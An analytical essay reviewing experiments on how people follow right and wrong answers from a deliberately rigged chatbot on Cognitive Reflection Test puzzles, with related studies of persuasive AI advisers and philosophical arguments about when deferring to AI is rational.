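| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

In four of the five groups, people followed right answers more often than wrong ones, but the gap was large only with payment and feedback. The gap in Study 1 was modest but statistically clear. The gaps in Study 2 were small enough to be due to chance. Even if every trial were independent, the plausible range for the gap would be about 0 to 11 percentage points without the time limit and −12 to 2 with it.

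The 7.6-point gap in Study 3 is harder to interpret. The published standard errors suggest a real difference of about 3 to 13 points. But Shaw and Nave tested the same contrast in a model that allows for differences among people and among puzzles, and found no significant difference (p = 0.841). They don't explain why the two results differ. The safest conclusion is that people without payment or feedback could tell right advice from wrong only weakly, if at all.

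### Measuring discrimination with d-prime

Near the top of the scale, a gap in percentage points understates how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who follows 93% of right answers has little room to follow more, so a 13-point gap there takes more discrimination than the same gap around 50%. Signal detection theory offers a measure that accounts for this.

Suppose a reader finds some of the chatbot's answers more convincing than others. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong answers are more convincing than some right ones. The reader follows any answer that is convincing enough to pass a threshold. A trusting reader has a low threshold and follows most answers, right or wrong, while a wary reader has a high threshold and follows few. D-prime is the difference between how convincing right and wrong answers are on average, measured in standard deviations.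 Moving the threshold changes how often the reader follows right and wrong answers, but it doesn't change d-prime.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this measure to AI advice. The formula is

d′ = z(follow rate for right advice) − z(follow rate for wrong advice)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. For Study 1, z is 1.45 for 92.7% and 0.83 for 79.8%, so d-prime is about 0.6.

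Berger and colleagues also calculate a response bias, which is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. A negative bias means a person leans towards following advice, whatever its quality. Shaw and Nave report neither measure, so the figures below are calculated from their follow rates. The middle column uses d-prime to give an estimate of how often people would pick the right answer if they saw one right and one wrong answer from the chatbot side by side. Guessing would give 50%.

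| | d-prime | Would pick the right answer from a pair | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.6 | 67% | −1.1 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 0.2 | 55% | −0.8 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | −0.1 | 46% | −0.5 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 0.3 | 59% | −1.0 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 1.2 | 81% | −0.8 |

These figures are calculated as if each group were one person and the impressions followed two bell curves of equal width. They are useful for comparing the groups, but the second decimal place isn't reliable.

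#### The missing first answer

Berger and colleagues calculated their own rates differently, counting only cases in which the person had at first disagreed with the AI. For some datasets, they had to infer this disagreement from the answers of people who worked without AI. Their ten datasets covered more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d-prime of about 0.4, within the range of the Wharton groups that had no payment or feedback. But the response bias is about +0.6, so people leaned towards ignoring the AI.

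Part of this contrast comes from how we count. In the ten datasets, the AI was right in 77 of every 100 cases. People disagreed with it at first in 21 of those 77 and switched to its answer in about 7, so their final answer matched the AI's in about 63 of the 77, or 82%. When the AI was wrong, their final answer matched its answer in about 55% of cases, by the same calculation. The same people therefore look stubborn if we count changes of mind (34% when the AI was right, 20% when it was wrong) and deferential if we count matching answers (82% and 55%).

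Shaw and Nave didn't ask participants for an answer before the chat, so they counted answers that matched the chatbot's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes that researchers can separate if they collect an initial answer. A person who started out right can keep the correct answer or give it up when the AI is wrong, and a person who started out wrong can accept or refuse the correction when the AI is right. The four outcomes don't cover people who had already thought of the lure when the chatbot gave it, whom Shaw and Nave counted as followers.

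### What the time limit did

The 30-second limit lowered accuracy by about the same amount without the chatbot (14 points) and with it (13 points).

In the raw figures, people with the time limit opened the chat slightly less often (49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9%) and followed it less often when they did, although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on it more. Most of the fall was in how often people followed correct answers, which dropped from 80.3% to 67.4%. Anyone who opened the chat on an AI-Accurate trial and didn't follow the answer must have typed a wrong number or run out of time. Many probably ran out of time, since it would be odd for a deadline to make people suspicious of correct answers in particular. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the deadline changed how selectively people followed the chatbot (p = 0.102).

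A narrower comparison from the pooled data, which leaves out blank answers, fits the study's prediction better. Among people who either followed a wrong answer or overrode it and solved the puzzle, time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following it (odds ratio 3.19). The confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. A deadline plausibly has some effect of this kind, since catching an error takes time.

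The paper's abstract also says that an accurate chatbot "buffered time-pressure costs". This is true of frequent users, whose accuracy on AI-Accurate trials fell by about nine points under the time limit, compared with 17.5 points for people who rarely or never opened the chat. But people who managed to use the chatbot repeatedly under the 30-second limit may just have been quicker. Across all participants in the pooled data, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on both AI-Accurate trials and solo puzzles, so having an accurate chatbot on the screen gave no protection on average.

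### What payment and feedback did

Payment and feedback had a much larger effect on how well people told right advice from wrong. People followed far fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers and slightly more of its right ones. If they had only grown warier of the chatbot, they would have followed fewer of both.

A general warning, by contrast, might change only how wary people are. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied how explanations of the risks of using chatbots for health information affected 500 participants. Those who saw the explanations trusted AI less than those who saw only a standard disclaimer, but felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on it. The study didn't test whether people could pick out bad answers.

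In Study 3, accuracy rose on every kind of puzzle:

| | Solo puzzle | AI-Accurate trials | AI-Faulty trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |
| Difference in points | 21.8 | 12.5 | 14.8 |

People scored highest when they had payment, feedback and an accurate chatbot together. But payment and feedback raised scores less on AI-Accurate trials than on the solo puzzle, even though the abstract says that an accurate chatbot "amplified incentive gains". The gain was probably smaller because people were already getting most of the AI-Accurate puzzles right.

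#### Why the accuracy gap barely moved

The gap in scores between AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials was 37.8 points without payment and feedback and 35.5 with them. Among frequent users, it narrowed from about 50 points to about 44. We might expect a much larger drop if people had become so much better at telling right advice from wrong.

The two kinds of gap measure different things. Take puzzles on which the chat is open, and suppose for simplicity that everyone who overrides a wrong answer goes on to solve the puzzle. Accuracy is then equal to the follow rate when the chatbot is right, and to 100 minus the follow rate when it is wrong. The accuracy gap works out as the *sum* of the two follow rates minus 100, whereas discrimination is the *difference* between them:

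| | Difference between follow rates | Sum of follow rates minus 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every answer | 0 | 100 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 7.6 | 67.6 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 34.5 | 49.9 |
| Follows only right answers | 100 | 0 |

People who received payment and feedback moved towards the last row on both measures. They moved less on the second, the accuracy gap, because following more of the chatbot's right answers widened it while following fewer wrong ones narrowed it. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers, so their scores still depended heavily on the chatbot.

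By this estimate, the accuracy gap on puzzles where people opened the chat should have narrowed by about 18 points, but among frequent users it narrowed by six. Their figures include puzzles on which they left the chat closed, where the chatbot's errors couldn't affect them, and this makes any change look smaller. The six-point figure is also imprecise, with the published standard errors giving a range from roughly −1 to 14 points, so the true narrowing may have been larger.

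#### Better judges of advice or better solvers

Because accuracy on the solo puzzle rose too, people may have resisted more wrong answers just because they solved more puzzles themselves.

To see how strongly this could affect the follow rates, imagine that Olga always opens the chat but ignores the reply and types her own answer, and that she gives the lure whenever she is wrong. If she solves 42% of the puzzles, her answer matches the chatbot's on 42% of AI-Accurate trials and 58% of AI-Faulty ones. If she tries harder and solves 64%, the figures are 64% and 36%. Her measured discrimination rises from −16 points to +28, although the chatbot didn't influence her in either case.

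The chatbot did influence real participants, and by two measures its influence was about the same with payment and feedback as without them. Without payment and feedback, accuracy was 42.4% on the solo puzzle and 30.7% on AI-Faulty trials, a loss of 11.7 points, or 28% of the correct answers participants would have given alone. With payment and feedback, the loss was 18.7 points, or 29%. An accurate chatbot corrected 45% of errors without payment and feedback and 47% with them.

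This evidence suggests that people got better at solving the problems but remained about as easy to mislead, relative to how well they did unaided. In absolute terms, wrong advice reduced their number of correct answers by more, because they would have got more right without it. The estimates are rough, with margins of error of about 13 points on the 28% and 9 points on the 29%, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement in resisting bad advice.

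The override rates suggest some improvement in telling right advice from wrong. People overrode 20.0% of wrong answers without payment and feedback, and 42.3% with them. If the rate had risen only in proportion to their accuracy when working alone, it would have reached about 30%. This comparison is weaker than the previous one because it covers only the puzzles on which people chose to open the chat, and payment and feedback may have changed that choice. Most likely, better solving explains much of the improvement, and closer scrutiny of the chatbot explains some of the rest.

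Payment and feedback always came together, and either could have produced these gains. Payment gives people a reason to check. People who learn from feedback that they have been getting answers wrong might start to doubt the chatbot, or might just realize that the puzzles contain traps. Knowing about the traps would also help on the solo puzzle, which came at a random point, after feedback on an average of three other puzzles. An experiment with four groups (payment, feedback, both and neither) would separate the effects.

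### Why the experiments can't measure trust calibration

To test whether people rely on an adviser to the right degree, researchers have to vary its reliability and see whether people's reliance changes with it. In the Wharton experiments, everyone's chatbot was right about half the time, so we know how much people relied on that chatbot, but not whether their reliance would have risen or fallen with its accuracy.

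Comparing reliance with reliability at this one level also gives different results depending on what counts as reliance. In Study 1, people who opened the chat followed its answer about 86% of the time, averaged over right and wrong answers. That looks far too high for a chatbot that is right half the time. But people opened the chat on only about half of the trials, so they followed it on about 46% of all trials, which looks almost perfectly calibrated. Neither comparison shows that people had any idea how reliable the chatbot was.

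Random assignment also removed the clues that people might normally use. If a chatbot tends to fail on long calculations or obscure facts, its users can learn to be careful with those. In these experiments, the errors fell on puzzles at random, and each came with a confident rationale. The main way to catch an error was to solve the puzzle or find the flaw in the rationale, so how well people told right advice from wrong mostly reflects how well they could check this kind of problem. People who are good at knowing when to be suspicious of AI would have had little chance to show it.

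Shaw and Nave have data for a small test of calibration. If the software chose at random, with even odds, whether the chatbot would be right or wrong on each puzzle, then about 30 of the 238 people with the chatbot in Study 1, or one in eight, would have received at least six right answers or at least six wrong ones out of seven. In Study 3, the researchers could check whether people who happened to get several wrong answers early on followed the chatbot less afterwards, and whether this happened only with feedback.

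### When the assistant was always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues varied the adviser's reliability directly. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. On the first four, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

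The adviser was usually an AI model (GPT-4.5, and later GPT-5) instructed to be as persuasive as possible. Participants knew it might sometimes be wrong. Those in the feedback groups saw the correct answer after each discussion. No group was paid for accuracy.

The table shows how often the AI won people over on the fifth question.

| | People | Feedback | Right on all four | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
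|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, conversations | 106 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, conversations | 97 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4, AI advisers | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Experiment 3 gives the clearest comparison because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI's argument supported the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of people gave up their correct answer when the AI had a perfect record, compared with 21% when it had been wrong every time. Without feedback, slightly more people gave up their answer with the always-wrong AI than with the one that had a perfect record, but that difference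 could easily be chance (p = 0.351).

So people adjusted their reliance to the AI's record when they had feedback, and showed no sign of doing so otherwise. Even with feedback, they adjusted only partly. In Experiment 1, the fifth question was one on which people had been unsure, and 61% of them switched to the AI's answer although the AI had just been wrong four times in a row. Some would have switched anyway, but 61% is clearly above the rate of about 40% that Jones and colleagues expected by chance for such uncertain answers.

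Experiment 3 also tested a one-line hint that gave the AI's answer with no discussion. With feedback, 25% of people switched after a hint from an AI with a perfect record and 6% after one from an AI that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Hints were less persuasive than discussion, but feedback had a similar effect in both cases, which suggests that people were learning how reliable the AI's answers were and didn't need a conversation to do so.

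#### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

In Experiment 1, people with feedback were partly calibrated, in that they took the AI's record into account, but they showed no discrimination between right and wrong advice on the fifth question. The advice persuaded 76% of those it steered towards the right answer and 82% of those it steered towards the wrong one, a difference that was not significant. This also made a perfect record dangerous in Experiment 3. After four correct answers, people had good reason to trust the AI, and most of them then accepted its wrong answer.

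The opposite happened in Experiment 3 among people who had conversations but no feedback. In the first four discussions, on questions they felt confident about, they could often tell good advice from bad. They sided with the AI in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people whose AI had been wrong in all four discussions were no harder to persuade on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

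How well people could tell right advice from wrong depended heavily on how confident they were to begin with. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that AI advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage of only about one percentage point among people who started out 50% confident in their answer, but about 17 points among those who started out 90% confident. People are most likely to consult a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to catch its errors.

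#### What this adds to the Wharton results

Nobody in these experiments earned money for correct answers, so feedback alone can change how far people rely on an AI. Feedback may well explain much of the change in reliance in Study 3 of the Wharton paper too. But Jones and colleagues gave more informative feedback. They offered only two choices and showed the correct answer, so people could see at once whether the AI had been right. Shaw and Nave told people only whether their own answer was correct.

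The AI that was right half the time is the closest match to the Wharton chatbot. In Experiment 1, where people had feedback, the share of people who switched to its answer after disagreeing with it fell from 77% to 54% over the first four questions. In Experiment 2, without feedback, the share did not fall in this way, and 88% of people still switched on the fifth question. This fits the high follow rates in the Wharton groups that had no feedback.

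The percentages in the two papers aren't comparable. Jones and colleagues counted how often people abandoned an answer they had already given, after up to five minutes with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Shaw and Nave counted how often people's answers matched the chatbot's. Those people may not have had an answer of their own, and the chatbot gave a short rationale only when asked.

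Experiment 4 also compared AI advisers with human ones, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. When the AI had a perfect record, 90% of people switched, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a reliable difference. In the first discussion, before the AI had any record, it won 83% of disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is mostly "lost rather than gained".

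## Whether following the chatbot was unreasonable

Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender "an uncritical abdication of reasoning itself", which makes it sound like a fault. Step by step, the case against a participant who accepted a wrong answer goes like this:

- The chatbot's answer was wrong.
- The participant could have checked it.
- Checking was cheap.
- Accepting the answer was therefore a failure of judgment.

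The first premise is true of every AI-Faulty trial, but it adds little to the case. Someone who copies "5 cents" without checking has made the same decision, on the same evidence, as someone who copies "10 cents". If the second person judged badly, so did the first, who happened to be given the correct answer. In *What does the CRT measure?*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) describes a detective who names the wrong culprit because the evidence is misleading, but who may still have reasoned well.

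Nave's remark on the call with The Capitol Forum that "it makes sense to surrender" if the AI is right has the same problem in reverse. People have to decide whether to follow the AI before they know if it is right, so whether following it is reasonable depends on how often they could expect it to be right.

### What participants had reason to expect

On the call, Shaw paraphrased the instructions as "you have ChatGPT access here". Participants therefore thought they were using a well-known product, and they were, except when they asked about the puzzle they were solving. Anyone who tested it with a different question would have noticed nothing odd. In Studies 1 and 2, nobody told participants afterwards which answers had been wrong.

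The task also seemed to suit a chatbot. Shaw and Nave, comparing their three systems, rate AI's accuracy as high in structured domains and "brittle in open-ended tasks", and a short puzzle with one numerical answer is highly structured. They don't report in the main text how often an unaltered GPT-4o solves these seven puzzles, but participants could reasonably have expected it to solve well over half.

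Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people adjusted to the quality of human advisers without feedback, for instance when an adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. The Wharton puzzles made a bad adviser unusually hard to spot, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one most people think of first. Someone who judged the chatbot against their own hunch of 10 cents would have thought it more reliable on the AI-Faulty trials, where it agreed with them, than on the trials where it correctly contradicted them.

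Shaw and Nave had a good reason not to tell participants that half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Telling them would have turned the study into a test of how people respond to a warning. But hiding this gave participants misleading evidence about the chatbot, which limits what the high follow rate can show about their judgment.

Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, and they chose film questions that the AI nearly always got wrong to rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for their results. This choice doesn't fully rule it out, because their participants didn't know that the AI was bad at film details.

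### What blind following would have cost

A participant in Study 1 who asked the chatbot about every puzzle and copied every answer would have scored about 50%, because the chatbot was rigged to be wrong half the time. People without the chatbot scored 45.8%, so copying every answer would not have lowered the average participant's score.

A participant who recognised and followed every right answer, and did as well as people without the chatbot on the rest, would have scored about 73%. They would have solved all of the half where the chatbot was right and 45.8% of the other half. This matches the standard Nave set for a good AI system in Wharton Executive Education's summary, that it "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong".

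Neither figure is in the paper, but both follow from its published accuracy rates. The table repeats the calculation for each group:

| | Without the chatbot | Copying every answer | Following only right answers | Actual score with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | 50% | 73% | 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 47% | 50% | 73% | 52% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 50% | 66% | 39% |
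| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42% | 50% | 71% | 50% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64% | 50% | 82% | 63% |

In Study 1, people lost little by deferring to the chatbot but missed most of what they could have gained by checking its answers. The earlier estimate of how often they solved AI-Faulty puzzles implies that they got roughly 54% to 56% right on the puzzles where they opened the chat. That is only about a fifth of the way from 50% to 73%.

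Wharton Executive Education concludes from the fall in accuracy on AI-Faulty trials that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." But deference also produced much of the 25-point gain on AI-Accurate trials.

Following the chatbot blindly would have been a bad policy for the group with payment and feedback, which would have lost 14 points. It would also have been bad for strong solvers in any group. Someone who can solve six of the seven puzzles alone does much worse by copying a chatbot that is right half the time, though someone who can solve only one does much better.

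#### How much checking seemed to be worth

These figures use the chatbot's true reliability, which participants didn't know. To judge their decisions, we need to know what checking was worth given what they expected. Checking helps only when the chatbot is wrong and the person can then solve the puzzle, so the expected gain is the share of wrong answers multiplied by the person's own success rate. For someone who solves 45.8% of puzzles alone:

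| Expected share of right answers | Score from copying | Score from checking | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 14 |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A person who expected the chatbot to be right nine times out of ten would therefore expect to gain one extra correct answer for about every 22 they checked. At Study 3's rate of 20 cents per correct answer, checking would be worth about a cent per puzzle, leaving aside the lottery. Shaw and Nave describe no bonus for correct answers in Studies 1 and 2. Checking may have taken little effort, but participants had reason to think they would lose little by skipping it.

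The table may understate the value of checking the chatbot's answers, which would make following them look more reasonable than it was. The calculation assumes that a person who discovers an error does no better on that puzzle than someone who never saw the chatbot's answer, but ruling out the lure should help some people find the correct answer.

### Whether people could have checked

The case against the participants is stronger here. Shaw said on the call that people can verify the intuitive answer "pretty easily", which is true for someone who knows how. A 10-cent ball makes the total $1.20. If the lily pads covered half the lake on day 24, they would cover all of it on day 25, not day 48. If 100 machines took 100 minutes to make 100 widgets, each machine would take 100 minutes per widget, but the puzzle implies that it takes five. These checks take seconds and don't depend on trusting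 anyone.

But many people find the puzzles harder than they look. Levy cites an experiment by Patel and colleagues that turned CRT puzzles into multiple-choice questions and left out the tempting wrong answer. The researchers encouraged participants to think carefully and assured them that one of the four options was correct, but participants still chose a wrong one 27% of the time. If checking an answer were as easy as it seems, nearly everyone could have found the right one by trying each option.

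People who received payment and feedback rejected about twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers as people who received neither. Shaw and Nave assigned people to these groups at random, so both groups probably had the same underlying ability. Many people in the second group could have caught more errors with payment and feedback, but that doesn't mean they could have done so without them, and they weren't to blame for lacking feedback that the researchers withheld.

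Other experiments help separate the effects of payment and feedback. Levy cites work by Janssen and colleagues in which people received feedback on several versions of the same CRT puzzle. They took longer to answer, but most didn't get more right. In other studies, brief explanations of how such puzzles work did help. The feedback result suggests that payment caused much of the 22-point rise in unaided accuracy in Study 3. However, the puzzles in that study were varied, and feedback may have alerted people to the traps.

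Payment can also change how people handle bad advice. In the last two of the five film experiments, small rewards and penalties without feedback raised accuracy from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14% when people had access to AI advice, but made no real difference when they didn't. In an earlier experiment, they raised accuracy with and without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity" to use their own judgment.

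Some of the Wharton participants could probably have caught the errors but lacked enough reason to try. It is fair to fault them for low effort, but fair to fault their judgment only if they should have expected the effort to be worthwhile. Many had little reason to expect that on an unpaid puzzle with a familiar chatbot.

### Why typing the lure may be rational

Levy defends people who do badly on the CRT without a chatbot. Levy argues that many of them are deferring to testimony, which is information people get from others rather than work out themselves. The usual view is that they are too lazy to question their intuition or lack the ability to find the right answer.

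Testimony can be implicit. If you ask where to post a parcel and someone tells you the post office is around the corner, you assume it is open. Levy thinks default options work similarly. When an employer enrols new staff at a particular savings rate, many people take it as a recommendation, and Levy cites experiments in which people read defaults as expert opinion.

Levy also argues that the wording of a CRT puzzle points people to an answer. The lily pad puzzle mentions 48 days and half a lake, which suggests halving 48. In ordinary conversation, people can rely on such hints because speakers usually try to be helpful. Trick questions exploit this expectation. In one of Levy's examples, Emily's father has three daughters, the first two are named April and May, and people are asked for the third daughter's name. The wording suggests June, but the answer is Emily.

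Levy then proposes that people who can't work out the answer should defer to the testimony they have, and that people who can see the answer for themselves should reject testimony that conflicts with it. Someone who is stuck on the lily pad problem and types 24 has followed this rule, but went wrong because the evidence was misleading.

The evidence for this account is indirect, as Levy says. One piece is a 2015 study by Barr and colleagues, in which people who scored lower on tests of analytic thinking, including the CRT, reported using search engines more. Barr and colleagues took this as a sign that those people avoid mental effort. The correlation also fits Levy's reading, which is that they may be deferring to an algorithm that is probably more accurate than they are.

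Levy also discusses a serious objection, based on some researchers' finding that puzzles without lures predict people's thinking styles just as well as the standard ones. If so, deferring to the lure can't be the main thing low scorers have in common. Levy doubts that the evidence is strong enough yet, and adds that low scorers may lack the mathematical tools for the puzzles, which isn't irrational either. That reply defends the claim that low scorers are rational, but deference may then explain less of their scores.

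### Whether the argument carries over to a chatbot

In one respect the argument is stronger for a chatbot. The chatbot told participants the intuitive wrong answer and gave a rationale for it, so the argument doesn't depend on treating a puzzle's wording as advice.

Shaw and Nave's experiments also come close to a test that Levy suggested, in which some people get the intuitive answer from a trustworthy source and others get it from an untrustworthy one. The Wharton participants, however, had only one source, which many of them probably trusted. Levy also predicted that people who are more inclined to rely on testimony would give the intuitive wrong answer more often. Participants who trusted AI more did follow its wrong answers more often, which fits this prediction, although they rated their trust only after the puzzles.

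Philosophers disagree about whether an AI's output counts as testimony. Freiman has proposed calling it "quasi-testimony", while *How is "AI testimony" possible?* argues that the extra category is unnecessary. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert. Whether the Wharton participants were reasonable to follow the chatbot depends little on these labels. People reasonably believe a thermometer because thermometers are usually right, even though a thermometer isn't an expert and doesn't testify.

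The condition in Levy's rule matters more, because the rule excuses only people who can't see the answer for themselves. By the earlier estimate, of every 80 times people followed a wrong answer in Study 1, they would have been wrong without the chatbot about 53 times, and the rule probably covers many of those cases. In the other 27 or so, they could have solved the puzzle themselves but may have opened the chat before trying. Levy doesn't say how hard a person must try before deferring, but someone who pasted in the puzzle without reading it can hardly say it was too difficult.

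#### When to defer to an AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) starts from the track-record argument, which philosophers first developed for human authorities. If an adviser is reliably more accurate than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its verdict outright instead of combining it with your own opinion. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, overruling it improves your accuracy only when your reason for disagreeing is good enough to make you more likely than the adviser to be right on that question. A completed calculation on a CRT puzzle would meet that standard, unlike a vague hunch.

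Lange rejects the idea that people should replace their reasons entirely. AI systems rarely show hesitation or self-doubt, so users may come to think of them as infallible and assume that they have already taken everything into account. Lange proposes that people defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but hold back in four situations. The right-hand column applies them to someone in Study 1:

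| Hold back if | A participant in Study 1 |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable | Hard to know, since nobody gave them its record on such puzzles |
| There is evidence of bias or repeated errors | Only if they had caught the errors themselves |
| An equally reliable source disagrees | Probably had no such source to consult |
| They have reasons of their own that the system may have missed | Yes, if they had put the answer back into the puzzle |

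On this view, it would be unreasonable to work out that 10 cents gives a total of $1.20 and then type 10 cents anyway. Probably few people did that, and most of those who followed the chatbot either never did the sum or got it wrong.

The four conditions don't specify whether a person must look for reasons to disagree. But Lange wants people to keep assessing a system's reliability and to stay actively engaged when they defer, and someone who copies an answer without reading it does neither. His default also covers only systems with an established advantage in the relevant area. Participants may have felt sure that ChatGPT was better than they were at such puzzles, but a general impression from daily use is weaker evidence than a tested record.

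### What Shaw and Nave say about rationality

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be "adaptive or even optimal", for example in assessing risks. Wharton Executive Education similarly says that deference may be rational in structured, well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. The CRT puzzles fit that description, so participants who thought they had an ordinary chatbot were deferring on the kind of task where deference seemed most sensible.

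In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, Shaw said that "turning off thought can be a good thing" and that a next step for research is to study when surrender is adaptive. Nave said on the call that policy shouldn't interfere with people who want to surrender and are willing to take responsibility for the result.

Shaw told Dolan that "the key issue is calibration", which he described as knowing when AI is helping you think and when it is doing the thinking for you. This differs from trust calibration, because someone can know that a chatbot is doing all the thinking and be right to let it, or can check some of its answers, feel in charge and still rely on it too much.

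Shaw's concern is therefore partly about awareness and control. He told Dolan that surrender can make reasoning faster and more accurate but shifts agency to the AI, and the paper warns that people may not know when or why they have deferred. Someone could reasonably rely on the chatbot without noticing that they were doing so. Participants weren't asked whether they knew how much they were relying on it, so the experiments can't show how common this was.

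When people want to protect their skills or critical thinking, Shaw recommends forming an answer first and then using AI to challenge or refine it. This would also help people apply Levy's rule, because they would find out whether they can solve a problem before deciding to defer. It might not have protected them from this chatbot, though. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, it gave the lure, so it would have agreed with anyone whose first answer was the lure.

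## How far the results reach beyond short puzzles

Shaw and Nave used one kind of puzzle, in controlled conditions, in a single session, and they list all three as limits of their work. For a figure like the 80% follow rate to carry over to a real use of AI, that use would have to share five features of the experiments:

- The question has one correct answer.
- It also has an appealing wrong answer, which the chatbot gives when it is wrong.
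- Little depends on getting it right.
- The person uses the chatbot in one short session.
- The chatbot is wrong about half the time.

### A medical question and a career decision

Shaw and Nave warn that accepting AI answers uncritically could do serious harm in medical triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. For example, someone with chest pain after a large meal might ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital.

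The Next Web applied the findings to life decisions. Its June article gives the example of Carolyn Yoo, a former software engineer who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help decide whether to leave her job.

| Feature of the experiments | Pavel's chest pain | Leaving a job |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Yes, he either needs urgent care or doesn't | No |
| Appealing wrong answer | Yes, that it is only indigestion | Unclear, since nobody can mark an answer wrong |
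| Low stakes | No | No |
| One short session | Probably | Often not |
| Wrong half the time | Very unlikely | Can't be defined |

Pavel's question shares three of the five features, but the two missing ones could change the follow rate a lot. The higher stakes might make him more careful, as payment and feedback seem to have done in Study 3. But he gets no immediate feedback, and he can't check the answer with simple arithmetic. If he doubts his own judgment, he might defer more than someone solving a puzzle. The experiments give a reason to worry that he would accept a confident "it's indigestion", especially if he already hoped that was true, but they can't show how likely that is.

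The career decision has no agreed right answer, so researchers can't estimate how often people follow wrong ones. They could instead measure whether people take the chatbot's advice, whether they can explain their choice and whether they later regret it. *Beyond Tools* (2025), a study of people who use language models heavily, argues that measures such as decision accuracy can't fully capture how people delegate everyday decisions. Many management decisions also lack an agreed right answer, so the same problem applies to Wharton Executive Education's statement that the findings have significant implications for managing people.

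The Next Web says the results came from controlled conditions, not real-world use, but adds that the phenomenon "is not confined to academic experiments". Its examples don't establish this claim. Yoo said she treated the chatbot as a mix of therapist and life coach, which could involve a great deal of thinking. The article also describes Moot, an app in which five AI personas debate a user's decision and vote on it. The app suggests that its makers expect demand for such advice, but it doesn't show whether users accept the verdict without scrutiny.

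On the call with The Capitol Forum, Shaw said surrender might spread from structured tasks to personal ones. Someone who gets good results from AI on code may come to trust it in general and then rely on it for questions about mental health, where its accuracy may be very different. This is plausible, but the experiments used only one kind of task, so they couldn't show whether trust in AI carries over from one kind to another.

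### What the CRT measures

CRT puzzles are supposed to separate intuition from deliberation, but they are also maths problems, so a person can get them wrong because they are bad at maths.

Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, tested whether CRT puzzles measure anything beyond mathematical ability. They gave 252 online workers six CRT-type puzzles, six ordinary maths problems that also had a quick, tempting wrong answer, and twelve maths problems that didn't. Few people were good at the maths problems but poor at the CRT puzzles, or the reverse, which suggests that resisting a lure is not a separate ability. The estimated correlation between the abilities behind the CRT puzzles and the other problems was 0.90, where 1 would mean that they were the same. In a second study, with 1,286 people preparing for a graduate admissions test, it was about 0.92.

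Most of the significance tests still favoured two abilities over one, but Attali and Bar-Hillel consider the two too similar to be worth separating. The lures also didn't make the test any better at predicting performance on other reasoning tasks. In the first study, five CRT puzzles predicted this performance as well as the five best problems without lures (a correlation of 0.52 for each). Attali and Bar-Hillel conclude that CRT puzzles are very good maths problems, but not a special kind of problem.

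The lures may still have an effect. On 10 of the 12 problems with a lure, people who gave the lure as their answer were faster on average than people who got the problem right, as we would expect if some of them stopped at their first idea. But a wrong answer alone doesn't show that a person failed to deliberate, because someone who is weak at maths could think hard and still get the problem wrong.

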